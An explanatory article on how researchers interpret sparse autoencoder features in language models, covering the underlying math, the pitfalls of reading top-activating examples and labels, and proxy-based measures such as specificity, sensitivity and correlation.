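# Interpreting a sparse feature from the contexts that activate it and the next tokens it predicts

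## What is a learned feature, and what does it mean to say what it does?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into a large number of parts, called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But they come out of training as numbered rows and columns in a matrix, without names, and someone has to work out what each one responds to and how it contributes to the model's predictions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that researchers have learned a great deal from the company's own tools, including SAEs, but that the tools' outputs are complex and still need interpreting.

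### From tokens to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Real vocabularies hold tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but four are enough to show the arithmetic: "the", "cat", "sat" and the full stop.

Suppose the text so far is "the cat". The model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each of the four tokens. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

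p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The table shows a set of logits before and after the logit of the full stop increases by 1.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 3 | 81% | 3 | 68% |
| . | 1 | 11% | 2 | 25% |
| the | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3% |
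| cat | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3% |

The probability of "sat" fell by 13 percentage points although its logit did not change, because the probabilities must sum to 1. For the same reason, adding 1 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between logits. The effect of an increase also depends on the token's starting logit. If the full stop's logit had started at −6, the same increase would have raised its probability from about 0.01% to 0.03%, too little to notice in the model's output.

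During training, the model's loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With the original logits, the loss is 0.21 if "sat" follows and 2.21 if the full stop does.

The logits are computed from a running vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each token position has its own vector, which starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer "reads" the vector by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its result. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do further computation at a single position. A matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

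### Neurons that respond to several things

An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which produces one number per token. Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If we know only that such a neuron is active, we can infer little about what the model is processing.

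The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, that is, its own mixture of neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in a tiny network trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, at other angles. This caused interference, because one feature then looks slightly like another, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

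Superposition may not fully explain polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues give an example where polysemanticity reduces loss without superposition. There are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron marks only the first context, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron marks two contexts together, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

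Two papers from 2026 are more favourable to neurons than earlier work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for nearly all of the model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement, so the task needs about as few neurons as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but compute an MLP layer's output from its input. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly worse over the wider range of activations. They also did badly on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching unit of each kind and looked at the text that activated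 it most. The transcoder feature was active at the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. The case for learned features now rests more on these narrow concepts and on weaker activations than on the idea that neurons can't be interpreted.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE takes in one activation vector x, recorded at one token position, either from the residual stream or from the neurons of an MLP layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

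f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

If x has n entries and the SAE has m features, then W_enc is a matrix with m rows and n columns, b_enc is a list of m numbers called biases, and f is the list of m feature activations. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. To compute the activation of a single feature i, we multiply x entry by entry with row i of W_enc, add up the products, add the feature's bias, and keep the result if it is positive. A feature is usually selective because of its bias. Take a feature with encoder row (1, 1) and bias −2. At x = (2, 1) its activation is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. At x = (0.5, 1) the sum is −0.5, so the feature is off.

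The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the active features:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Each d_i is the feature direction of feature i, a vector with n entries, and b_dec is a fixed offset. If the example feature has the direction (0, 1), it contributes 1 × (0, 1) to the reconstruction x̂ at the first point and nothing at the second.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

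‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activation, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, and so pushes most features to zero on most tokens. Bricken and colleagues hold every d_i at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. They also subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which is equivalent to changing the encoder bias.

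Later designs mostly change how the autoencoder sets features to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen, including TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Researchers still use the plain ReLU form, for instance in *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering which language a model writes in.

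The number of features m is normally much larger than n. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

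### What a feature reads and what it writes

A feature's encoder row and bias determine when it is on, and its decoder direction determines what it contributes when it is. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder as reading from the residual stream and the decoder as writing into it.

A feature "writes" only in a loose sense, because the SAE is not part of the language model. The product f_i d_i is the share of the vector x that the SAE attributes to feature i. Later layers act on x as a whole, which already includes that share. To say that a feature changes something is therefore to claim that an intervention, either removing f_i d_i from x or adding more of it, would change the rest of the computation in a particular way.

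A feature's encoder and decoder vectors need not match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same vector for both, partly to avoid choosing which of the two represents the feature. Most later SAEs allow them to differ. Liu and Deng measured how much they differ using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. (The example feature above, with (1, 1) and (0, 1), scores 0.71.) The average was about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, dropping to 0.55 in early layers, and well below the Gemma values in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Bricken and colleagues had noticed one reason for the difference. When several features have similar directions, their encoder vectors point further apart, which helps prevent one feature from activating in place of another.

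To understand a feature, we need to find out when it is on and what it changes. For example, one feature found by Cunningham and colleagues is on mainly at apostrophes, and removing it chiefly lowers the logit of "s", the token that completes "let's" and most possessives. The label "apostrophe feature" would describe it only loosely, because the same SAE has other features that are on at the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

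Liu and Deng argue that most interpretation has considered only the contexts that activate a feature. These contexts are correlations, and they do not specify what would happen if the feature were off. Some features may be interpretable only from their inputs or only from their outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that early-layer features often align with particular input tokens but rarely with output tokens, while late-layer features show the reverse. Some directions mainly change which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to, and a list of promoted tokens would not show that effect.

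### An independent check

The training loss of a standard SAE depends only on x, x̂ and the feature activations. It does not reward a direction for having a sensible effect on the model's output, or any effect at all. A feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the training text that survives in the model's activations but that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues argue that if a feature is active on Arabic text and also raises the logits of Arabic tokens, the agreement is evidence that the model does use it, because SAE training did nothing to produce that agreement.

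This check is needed because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee relevance to the output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP layer and added a trained linear correction, the result reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output worse. Some of what the transcoders had learned to reconstruct made no difference to the model's behaviour. The check is not fully independent, though, because the language model's training shaped x to be useful for prediction, so activations carry information about outputs before any SAE is trained on them.

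The argument does not fully apply to "end-to-end" SAEs, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines as SAEs trained on the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction in place. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes a version that takes less compute, with ordinary training followed by brief fine-tuning on both the reconstruction error and this difference. The effects of these features on the output still show what they do, but a sensible effect is weaker evidence because training rewarded the SAE for preserving the model's outputs.

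### The one-layer model of 2023

Much of the detailed evidence about single features comes from a model that Bricken and colleagues built to study them. It has one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and a residual stream of only 128 dimensions. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, then trained a second copy from a different random start to see whether the same features would reappear. The two copies are called A and B.

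Each SAE was trained on about 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons, rather than from the residual stream. The SAEs range in size from 512 to 131,072 features. The authors concentrated on a run called A/1, which has 4,096 features, or eight per neuron; A/1/3450 means feature 3450 of that run. In a sample of 100 million examples, 168 of the features were never active and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million, which leaves 3,636.

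In a model this small, only a matrix multiplication, a rescaling step and the unembedding follow the MLP layer, so a feature's effect on the logits is very nearly proportional to its activation. In a deeper model, later layers can amplify, transform or cancel a feature's contribution. "Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that the small model's simplicity also makes its results less certain to carry over to larger models. The features are an incomplete description even of this model. Replacing the real neuron activations with the A/1 reconstruction preserves 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and the other 21% lies outside all 4,096 features.

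## What can the texts that activate a feature most strongly tell us?

Most interpretations of a feature start from a list of the texts that activate it most strongly. To make the list, we run the language model over a large corpus, record the vector x at every token position, and use the SAE's encoder to compute the feature's activation from each vector. Then we take the positions with the highest activations and print each with the text around it, marking the tokens on which the feature is active. Our first hypothesis is that the feature responds to whatever these snippets have in common.

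The marks matter because each activation belongs to a single token. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied a feature of Llama 3.1 8B labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a passage about a café, the feature activates on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". Without the marks, the passage might suggest a feature for cafés or food writing.

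The text before the marked token and the text after it provide different kinds of evidence. In models that predict the next token, no position receives information from later ones, so the words that follow can't have caused the activation, but they show what the model had to predict there. If the snippets have little in common except what comes next, the feature may be easier to describe by its effect on the output.

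Even when every snippet has the same marked token, the feature may respond to that token only in certain contexts. In one of the larger SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts. To tell such a feature from a general "the" feature, we need examples of "the" on which it is off, and a list of the strongest activations contains none. For this reason, when Bricken and colleagues had a language model write explanations, they added ten examples of the top tokens in other contexts.

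### What a dashboard shows

Researchers usually read these snippets on a dashboard, a page that collects the evidence about one feature. The dashboards of Bricken and colleagues colour each token by the feature's activation. They show the strongest examples first, then samples from weaker levels, and include a histogram of the activations. They also list the next tokens that the feature promotes and underline the tokens whose predictions change when the feature is removed. The examples come from 100 million tokens, ten from each of about ten million contexts. Each snippet shows four tokens on either side of the selected token.

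Neuronpedia, a public website, offers similar pages for open models. Its dashboards for one set of Gemma-2-2B SAEs draw on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *From Input to Output*).

Checking a feature's density, the share of all tokens that activate it, is worthwhile before reading any examples. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that is active on 96.67% of tokens. Whatever its strongest examples have in common, that label can't describe a feature that is active on almost every token.

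The maximum can also be misleading. Another feature in the same study, labeled "monetary values and financial information", reaches its highest activation of 156 only at the special marker that opens every text. A ranking of its raw activations would fill up with the openings of texts, whatever they were about, so it makes sense to leave that position out.

### Why the top is a poor sample

If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus and we read its top 20 snippets, we have seen 0.2% of its active tokens. This is typical, because the features Bricken and colleagues found mostly have densities between one in a million and one in a thousand, which is between 100 and 100,000 active tokens in a corpus of 100 million.

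The 20 snippets are also the least typical of the texts that activate the feature. If the 500 strongest activations are all on Korean text and the other 9,500 are on something else, the top 20 will show only Korean. Bricken and colleagues say that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest activations, and that their other uses appear only at lower activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoder features fits this description.

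Drawing 20 active tokens at random would remove the bias, but it can still miss some of the feature's uses. A second use that accounts for 10% of the active tokens has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of not appearing in the sample. Weak activations also usually far outnumber strong ones, so a random sample may contain hardly any strong ones.

Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled equally from each. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored intervals blind. For each feature or neuron, he formed an interpretation from the promoted tokens and the examples in all intervals, and rated it as follows.

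| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because an interval that gets full marks for its promoted tokens can't earn points in the row below. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, so he could not form any hypothesis for the typical neuron. The paper describes scores above 8 as quite interpretable, but calls this threshold very subjective.

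The gap is large enough to be credible despite considerable doubt about the method, but the score of 12 is less reliable. It comes from one annotator, who was also an author, and from about two and a half intervals per unit. The score also depends on more than the contexts, because a feature with perfectly consistent contexts but no fitting promoted tokens would get at most 11.

Within a feature, examples from weaker activation intervals fitted the interpretation less well than those from stronger ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature may lie at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find. For example, if one concept points along (1, 0) and an unrelated one along (0, 1), an encoder row of (0.95, 0.31) is about 18 degrees off the first. With a bias of −0.2, the first concept gives an activation of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 and the second gives 0.31 − 0.2 = 0.11, so the second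 appears only among the weak examples.

Wider sampling has drawbacks too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave a language model 40 examples of each feature and compared ways of choosing them. The most strongly activating examples led to concise, specific interpretations that fitted those examples but not the rest of the distribution. Samples from each tenth of the distribution sometimes led to interpretations too broad to mean much. Interpreting each activation level separately, as Jermyn did, avoids the need for one phrase that covers them all.

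### Weighting examples by activation

If the weak examples don't fit, how much does that matter? One answer is to count each example in proportion to its activation. For a hypothesis such as "text about cooking", we add up the feature's activation over the active tokens that are in text about cooking, and divide by its activation over all tokens:

weighted share = (sum of f over active tokens in the context) / (sum of f over all active tokens)

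Take a feature with two levels of activation:

| Activation | Active tokens | Share about cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 30% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 98% |

Of the feature's 10,000 active tokens, 3,680 (37%) are about cooking. The share is 74% when tokens are weighted by activation, because cooking tokens account for 9,190 of the total activation of 12,500 (4,500 from weak tokens and 8,000 from strong ones). Nearly all of the top 20 snippets are about cooking, so someone who read only those would not arrive at either figure.

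Weighting examples by activation strength makes sense if stronger activations affect the output more. In the one-layer model, an activation of 8 moves the logits about 16 times as much as one of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues, who plot activations this way for single features, acknowledge that there is no conclusive argument for weighting in larger models. Weighting also makes a second, weaker use of the feature look small without explaining it, and a huge activation at the start of every text would outweigh all the others.

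Sampling equally from each activation interval gives strong activations far more than their natural share of the examples. Weighting each example by how common its interval is corrects for this. Bricken and colleagues tried this when scoring predictions of a feature's activation, with random tokens included. Nearly all the weight fell on tokens where the feature was off, so a description could score well by almost always predicting zero. Frequency weights therefore mostly test whether a description identifies when the feature is off, while activation weights test whether it covers the cases that probably matter most to the output.

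### The corpus can decide the reading

All of these samples come from some corpus, and a different corpus can produce a different interpretation. The classic demonstration used neurons and predates SAEs for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by a single vector and listed the ten sentences with the highest value on a given neuron.

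In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each list on its own would have supported a confident label for the neuron.

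Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the set had been chosen. Both found one in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were real. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora in the study. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets chosen by ranking sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is special.

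Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space. Going far enough in any direction within one corpus therefore leads to a small group of similar sentences, which will share a theme even if the direction is unrelated to it. Readers also contribute to the illusion. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

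Some directions did show a consistent relationship with particular words. The paper sorted sentences into five levels of activation and checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily from level to level. Depending on the corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four corpora, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

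A neuron has some value on every sentence, so it always has ten strongest examples, even in a corpus that contains nothing it tracks. This is less of a problem for SAE features, which are off most of the time and may have no examples in such a corpus. An empty dashboard may therefore mean that the corpus is wrong for that feature. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never activated in ten million tokens of one public corpus, compared with only 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

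But features that do activate can still be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately written descriptions predicted the activations of about 250 features in different corpora. By one measure, the ten best-described features on the Pile and the ten best on C4, another general web text corpus, overlapped less than two randomly chosen sets of ten would. The two corpora are so similar that specialised features can't easily explain this.

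Part of the cause is sampling noise. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same corpus, the features at the top of the ranking changed about as much as they did between corpora on three of the four measures. These results concern scores for descriptions that a language model wrote, so they don't show that a feature's meaning changes with the corpus, as neuron 221's seemed to. They do suggest checking a label on both a fresh draw from the same corpus and a second corpus.

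### When the snippet is too short

A snippet can also be too short to show what a feature responds to. For example, a feature might be active only in DNA sequences from one species. With four tokens of context on each side, every example would be a run of the letters A, C, G and T and would look like any other DNA. The species name might be in a heading hundreds of tokens earlier. The label "DNA" would be correct but much too broad, and reading more snippets of the same length would not help.

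Paulo and colleagues used snippets of 32 tokens. They found this length was enough for most features but expected to miss those that depend on longer contexts. Longer snippets would have meant showing fewer examples or paying for a more powerful model to read them.

The length of the text given to the language model also affects whether a feature activates at all. When Paulo and colleagues fed the model 256 tokens at a time, 15% of features never activated. With 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, the figure fell to 5%. Some features may activate only after a lot of preceding text, and if the model is given only short texts, no choice of snippet will show them.

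### When the examples leave out the trigger

The list of activating examples for feature 1830 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B was misleading. Neuronpedia had 45 examples, mostly of the English word "the". Liu and colleagues fed the model each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, preceded only by the opening marker. The feature activated on 22 of them, none of which appeared in the 45 examples.

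The text that activated the feature most strongly was "InThe", written as one word, with an activation of 40.25. "inthe" reached 29, and the Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which all mean "in the", reached between 15 and 22. Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated it. The feature seems to respond to words for "in the" across languages, which a reader of the dashboard would have been unlikely to guess. Liu and colleagues then tested the narrower hypothesis that the feature responds to Italian words of this kind. It was active in exactly the test sentences where the hypothesis predicted it would be.

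The missing tokens may well occur in Neuronpedia's corpus. We know only that they don't appear in the displayed examples. Either way, the remedy is to try inputs that aren't on the list.

Testing single tokens has the opposite weakness, because it removes the context. Another feature in the same layer stayed at zero for every token in the vocabulary when each was tested alone. When Liu and colleagues put "Despite" in front of each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, most strongly "soundness" and "flawless". A corpus would supply such contexts without anyone having to think of them.

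### When the label hides what the feature depends on

Even a good set of examples is usually reduced to a short label, and most people who use the feature later will read only the label. Ronge and colleagues used their own short texts to test labels that a language model had written for features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labeled "references to coffee" activated on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". One labeled as the word "Morocco" activated on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, activated just as strongly on a text about a photographer adjusting the exposure for a sunset.

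In these three cases, the feature responds to a piece of text, but the label names a concept that often appears with that text. The word "coffee" is much more common than "coffins" in most corpora, so nearly all the top examples of a feature that responds to "coff" could be about coffee. Labeling the feature "coffee" would then be wrong, even though the list of examples is accurate.

A feature can also depend mostly on the words before a token, while its label mentions only what tends to follow those words. For example, a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is off when the text is only the word "coffee". It is on after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", and stays on when the drink is poison.

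Changing one thing at a time exposed the flaws in these labels. "Cup of coffee" and "cup of poison" differ in a single word, as do "coffee from Africa" and "zebras from Africa". The second pair supported the label of a feature for topics related to coffee, including its origins. The feature was on at "Africa" in the coffee phrase and off in the zebra phrase. Such tests need only a few sentences and the encoder. But Ronge and colleagues picked their cases by hand, so we can't tell from their study how many labels would fail.

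*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a feature's strong contexts share a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could account for. The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from an SAE for Qwen3.5-9B-Base and looked at ten strong contexts for each, all from different documents. Only 17.2% of the features had at least six contexts that shared such a meaning or function.

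Some of the features that failed are still interpretable, since many surface patterns are easy to describe. One feature in the study activates on "wait" when a model is reconsidering a step in its reasoning, and also in ordinary uses such as "please wait by the entrance". Anyone who saw it only in reasoning text would probably call it a backtracking feature. The label "the word 'wait'" is less interesting, but it covers both uses.

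## How closely does a feature track a context that we can define?

Reading examples of a feature produces a guess, such as "this feature is on in Arabic text". To measure how good the guess is, we need a program that can decide whether each of millions of tokens belongs to the supposed context. Bricken and colleagues call such a program a proxy. In their one-layer model, they built proxies for four features, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (binary data written as letters and digits). They picked these features because a few rules about characters are enough to recognise the contexts. Most features are harder to test. For example, there is no simple rule for deciding whether a token comes from a text about fantasy games.

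### Building a proxy

Each proxy is a log-likelihood ratio. For a string s, it is

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s | context) is the probability of the string within the context, and P(s) is its probability in the corpus as a whole. A score above zero means the string is more likely in the context than in the corpus as a whole. Features act almost linearly on the logits, so Bricken and colleagues expected activations to follow log-likelihoods and chose this form for the score.

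"Towards Monosemanticity" estimates P(s), the probability of a string s in the corpus, by multiplying the corpus frequencies of its tokens. It models DNA as a random string in which A, C, G and T each have probability 1/4. Suppose the token "CAT" accounts for one in 100,000 tokens of the corpus. Its probability as DNA is (1/4)³, or 1/64, which is about 1,560 times its corpus probability. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 7.4. If "CAT" were scored alone, it would count as DNA even in a headline, so the DNA proxy always scores at least two tokens together. If the token before "CAT" is "THE", the string contains letters that DNA lacks, and the score drops far below zero.

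The base64 proxy works the same way, assigning probability 1/64 to each of the 64 permitted characters and 10⁻¹⁰ to any other. Ordinary words get low scores even though their letters are all permitted. The word "information", for example, has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ as a random string but is common as a single English token.

To identify a script, the method uses the blocks of character codes that Unicode assigns to it. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) equals P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic), so P(s) cancels and the score becomes log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ). The script proxies are close to yes-or-no tests because Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character is Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If 0.13% of tokens are Arabic, the score is 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second.

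A feature's activation can also depend on earlier tokens, so the proxy scores several strings that end at the current token and keeps the highest score.

### Specificity, sensitivity and correlation

With a proxy, we can sort every token by whether it is in the context and whether the feature is active. The table does this for a hypothetical million tokens. The percentage of all tokens that are Arabic, and the percentage of tokens activating the feature that are Arabic, match the figures that Bricken and colleagues report for their Arabic feature, but the total of 1,000 activations is invented.

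| | Feature on | Feature off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 810 | 490 | 1,300 |
| Not Arabic | 190 | 998,510 | 998,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity is the share of the feature's active tokens that are in the context, here 810 / 1,000 = 0.81. Sensitivity is the share of the context's tokens on which the feature is active, here 810 / 1,300 = 0.62.

Statisticians usually call these two quantities precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative, which is a different quantity. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps precision and recall because it treats the label as a prediction of when the unit is active, rather than the unit as a detector of the context.

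Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity than on sensitivity because specificity bears directly on polysemanticity. A feature that activates in several unrelated contexts can't have high specificity for one rare context. A feature with low sensitivity may still have a single meaning, but a narrower one than its label suggests.

Pearson correlation combines the two. If a tokens are in the context with the feature on, b are outside it with the feature on, c are in it with the feature off, and d are neither, then

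r = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d) )

For the table, r is 0.71. When the context is rare, d is enormous compared with the other counts. Both b + d and c + d are then almost equal to d, and bc is negligible next to ad. The d's cancel, which leaves

r ≈ √( a/(a + b) × a/(a + c) ) = √( specificity × sensitivity )

In the example, √(0.81 × 0.62) is also 0.71. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (Crall, 2023) gives a full proof. Ecologists had already noted the result, because they did not want a comparison of two meadow flowers to depend on how many sites where neither grows, such as swamps and cities, were in the survey.

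We can't tell from a correlation alone whether a feature's specificity or its sensitivity is low. A feature with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.71, and so does a feature with a specificity of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1.

The formula above treats the feature as either on or off, but Bricken and colleagues report correlations that use activation strength, which can raise or lower the result. If the 190 activations outside Arabic text have strength 1 and the 810 inside it have strength 5, the correlation rises to 0.79 because the errors are weak. If half of the 810 instead have strength 2 and half have strength 8, their average is still 5, but the correlation drops to 0.67. Specificity and sensitivity are the same in all these cases. A feature whose strength varies within its context can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no proxy, even if it is on at exactly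 the right tokens.

### Why accuracy is useless here

Accuracy, the share of all tokens on which the feature and the proxy agree, is 99.93% in the example. A feature that was never on would score 99.87%. Nearly all the agreement comes from non-Arabic tokens on which the feature is off.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for this kind of weakness by damaging correct labels. In one test they removed a random half of the inputs marked as belonging to a concept, and in the other they doubled the number of marked inputs by adding wrong ones at random. A useful score should fall in both tests. Across neurons from several vision and language models, the accuracy score fell noticeably for 24% of neurons in the first test and 70% in the second.

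Adding wrong inputs to a label never lowered its specificity, because a broader label can only include more of the active tokens. The label "text" would get a perfect score. Sensitivity has the opposite bias, and removing correct inputs often did not lower it. Correlation passed both tests, as did the F1 score, which is 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity), or 0.70 for the Arabic example.

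Correlation passed only when the inputs were a fair sample. When half the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly and half were random, correlation often missed labels that were too broad. A small random sample contains few tokens from a rare context, so it misses the cases where the context is present but the feature is off. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem for the Arabic feature by computing its correlation over 40 million tokens.

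### Four features and their proxies

The table shows how closely each of the four features follows its proxy. The last column gives each feature's correlation with the most similar feature from model B, the second copy of the language model.

| Context | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with model B's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
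| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

All four features agree better with their counterparts than with their proxies. If the poor fit to the proxies came mainly from noise in the SAE's training, the counterparts would not share it. So either the proxies differ from the contexts they stand for, or the features track something slightly different from what their labels describe.

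The Arabic feature responds almost only to Arabic script when it is strongly active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script's share of active tokens is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. Most of the feature's total activation therefore comes from Arabic text.

A/1/3450 is less sensitive to Arabic text because other features cover part of it. In a set of random examples, Bricken and colleagues found that the feature was off at five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"). Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was on in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, because Unicode text stores each of them as two bytes. A/1/3450 is typically on only at the second token, while A/1/3399 is on at the first.

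The DNA feature has no such companion features, and it disagrees with the proxy mainly because the proxy is too strict. The proxy rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. It also rejects the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where the feature is active just before the sequence begins and predicting DNA is useful. Bricken and colleagues examined random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. In all but two of the cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature correctly indicated DNA. The correlation of 0.8 therefore probably understates how well the feature tracks DNA, although the feature may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence.

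The Hebrew feature activates weakly in other languages with their own scripts, which lowers its specificity. Some of its strong activations are on spaces and punctuation, which the proxy counts as non-Hebrew even in a Hebrew sentence. A companion feature, A/1/1016, activates on the first byte of Hebrew letters. If every letter took two tokens and the main feature activated only on the second, its sensitivity would be 0.5. Treating activations as on or off, its correlation with the proxy could then be at most about 0.71, even if it never activated outside Hebrew.

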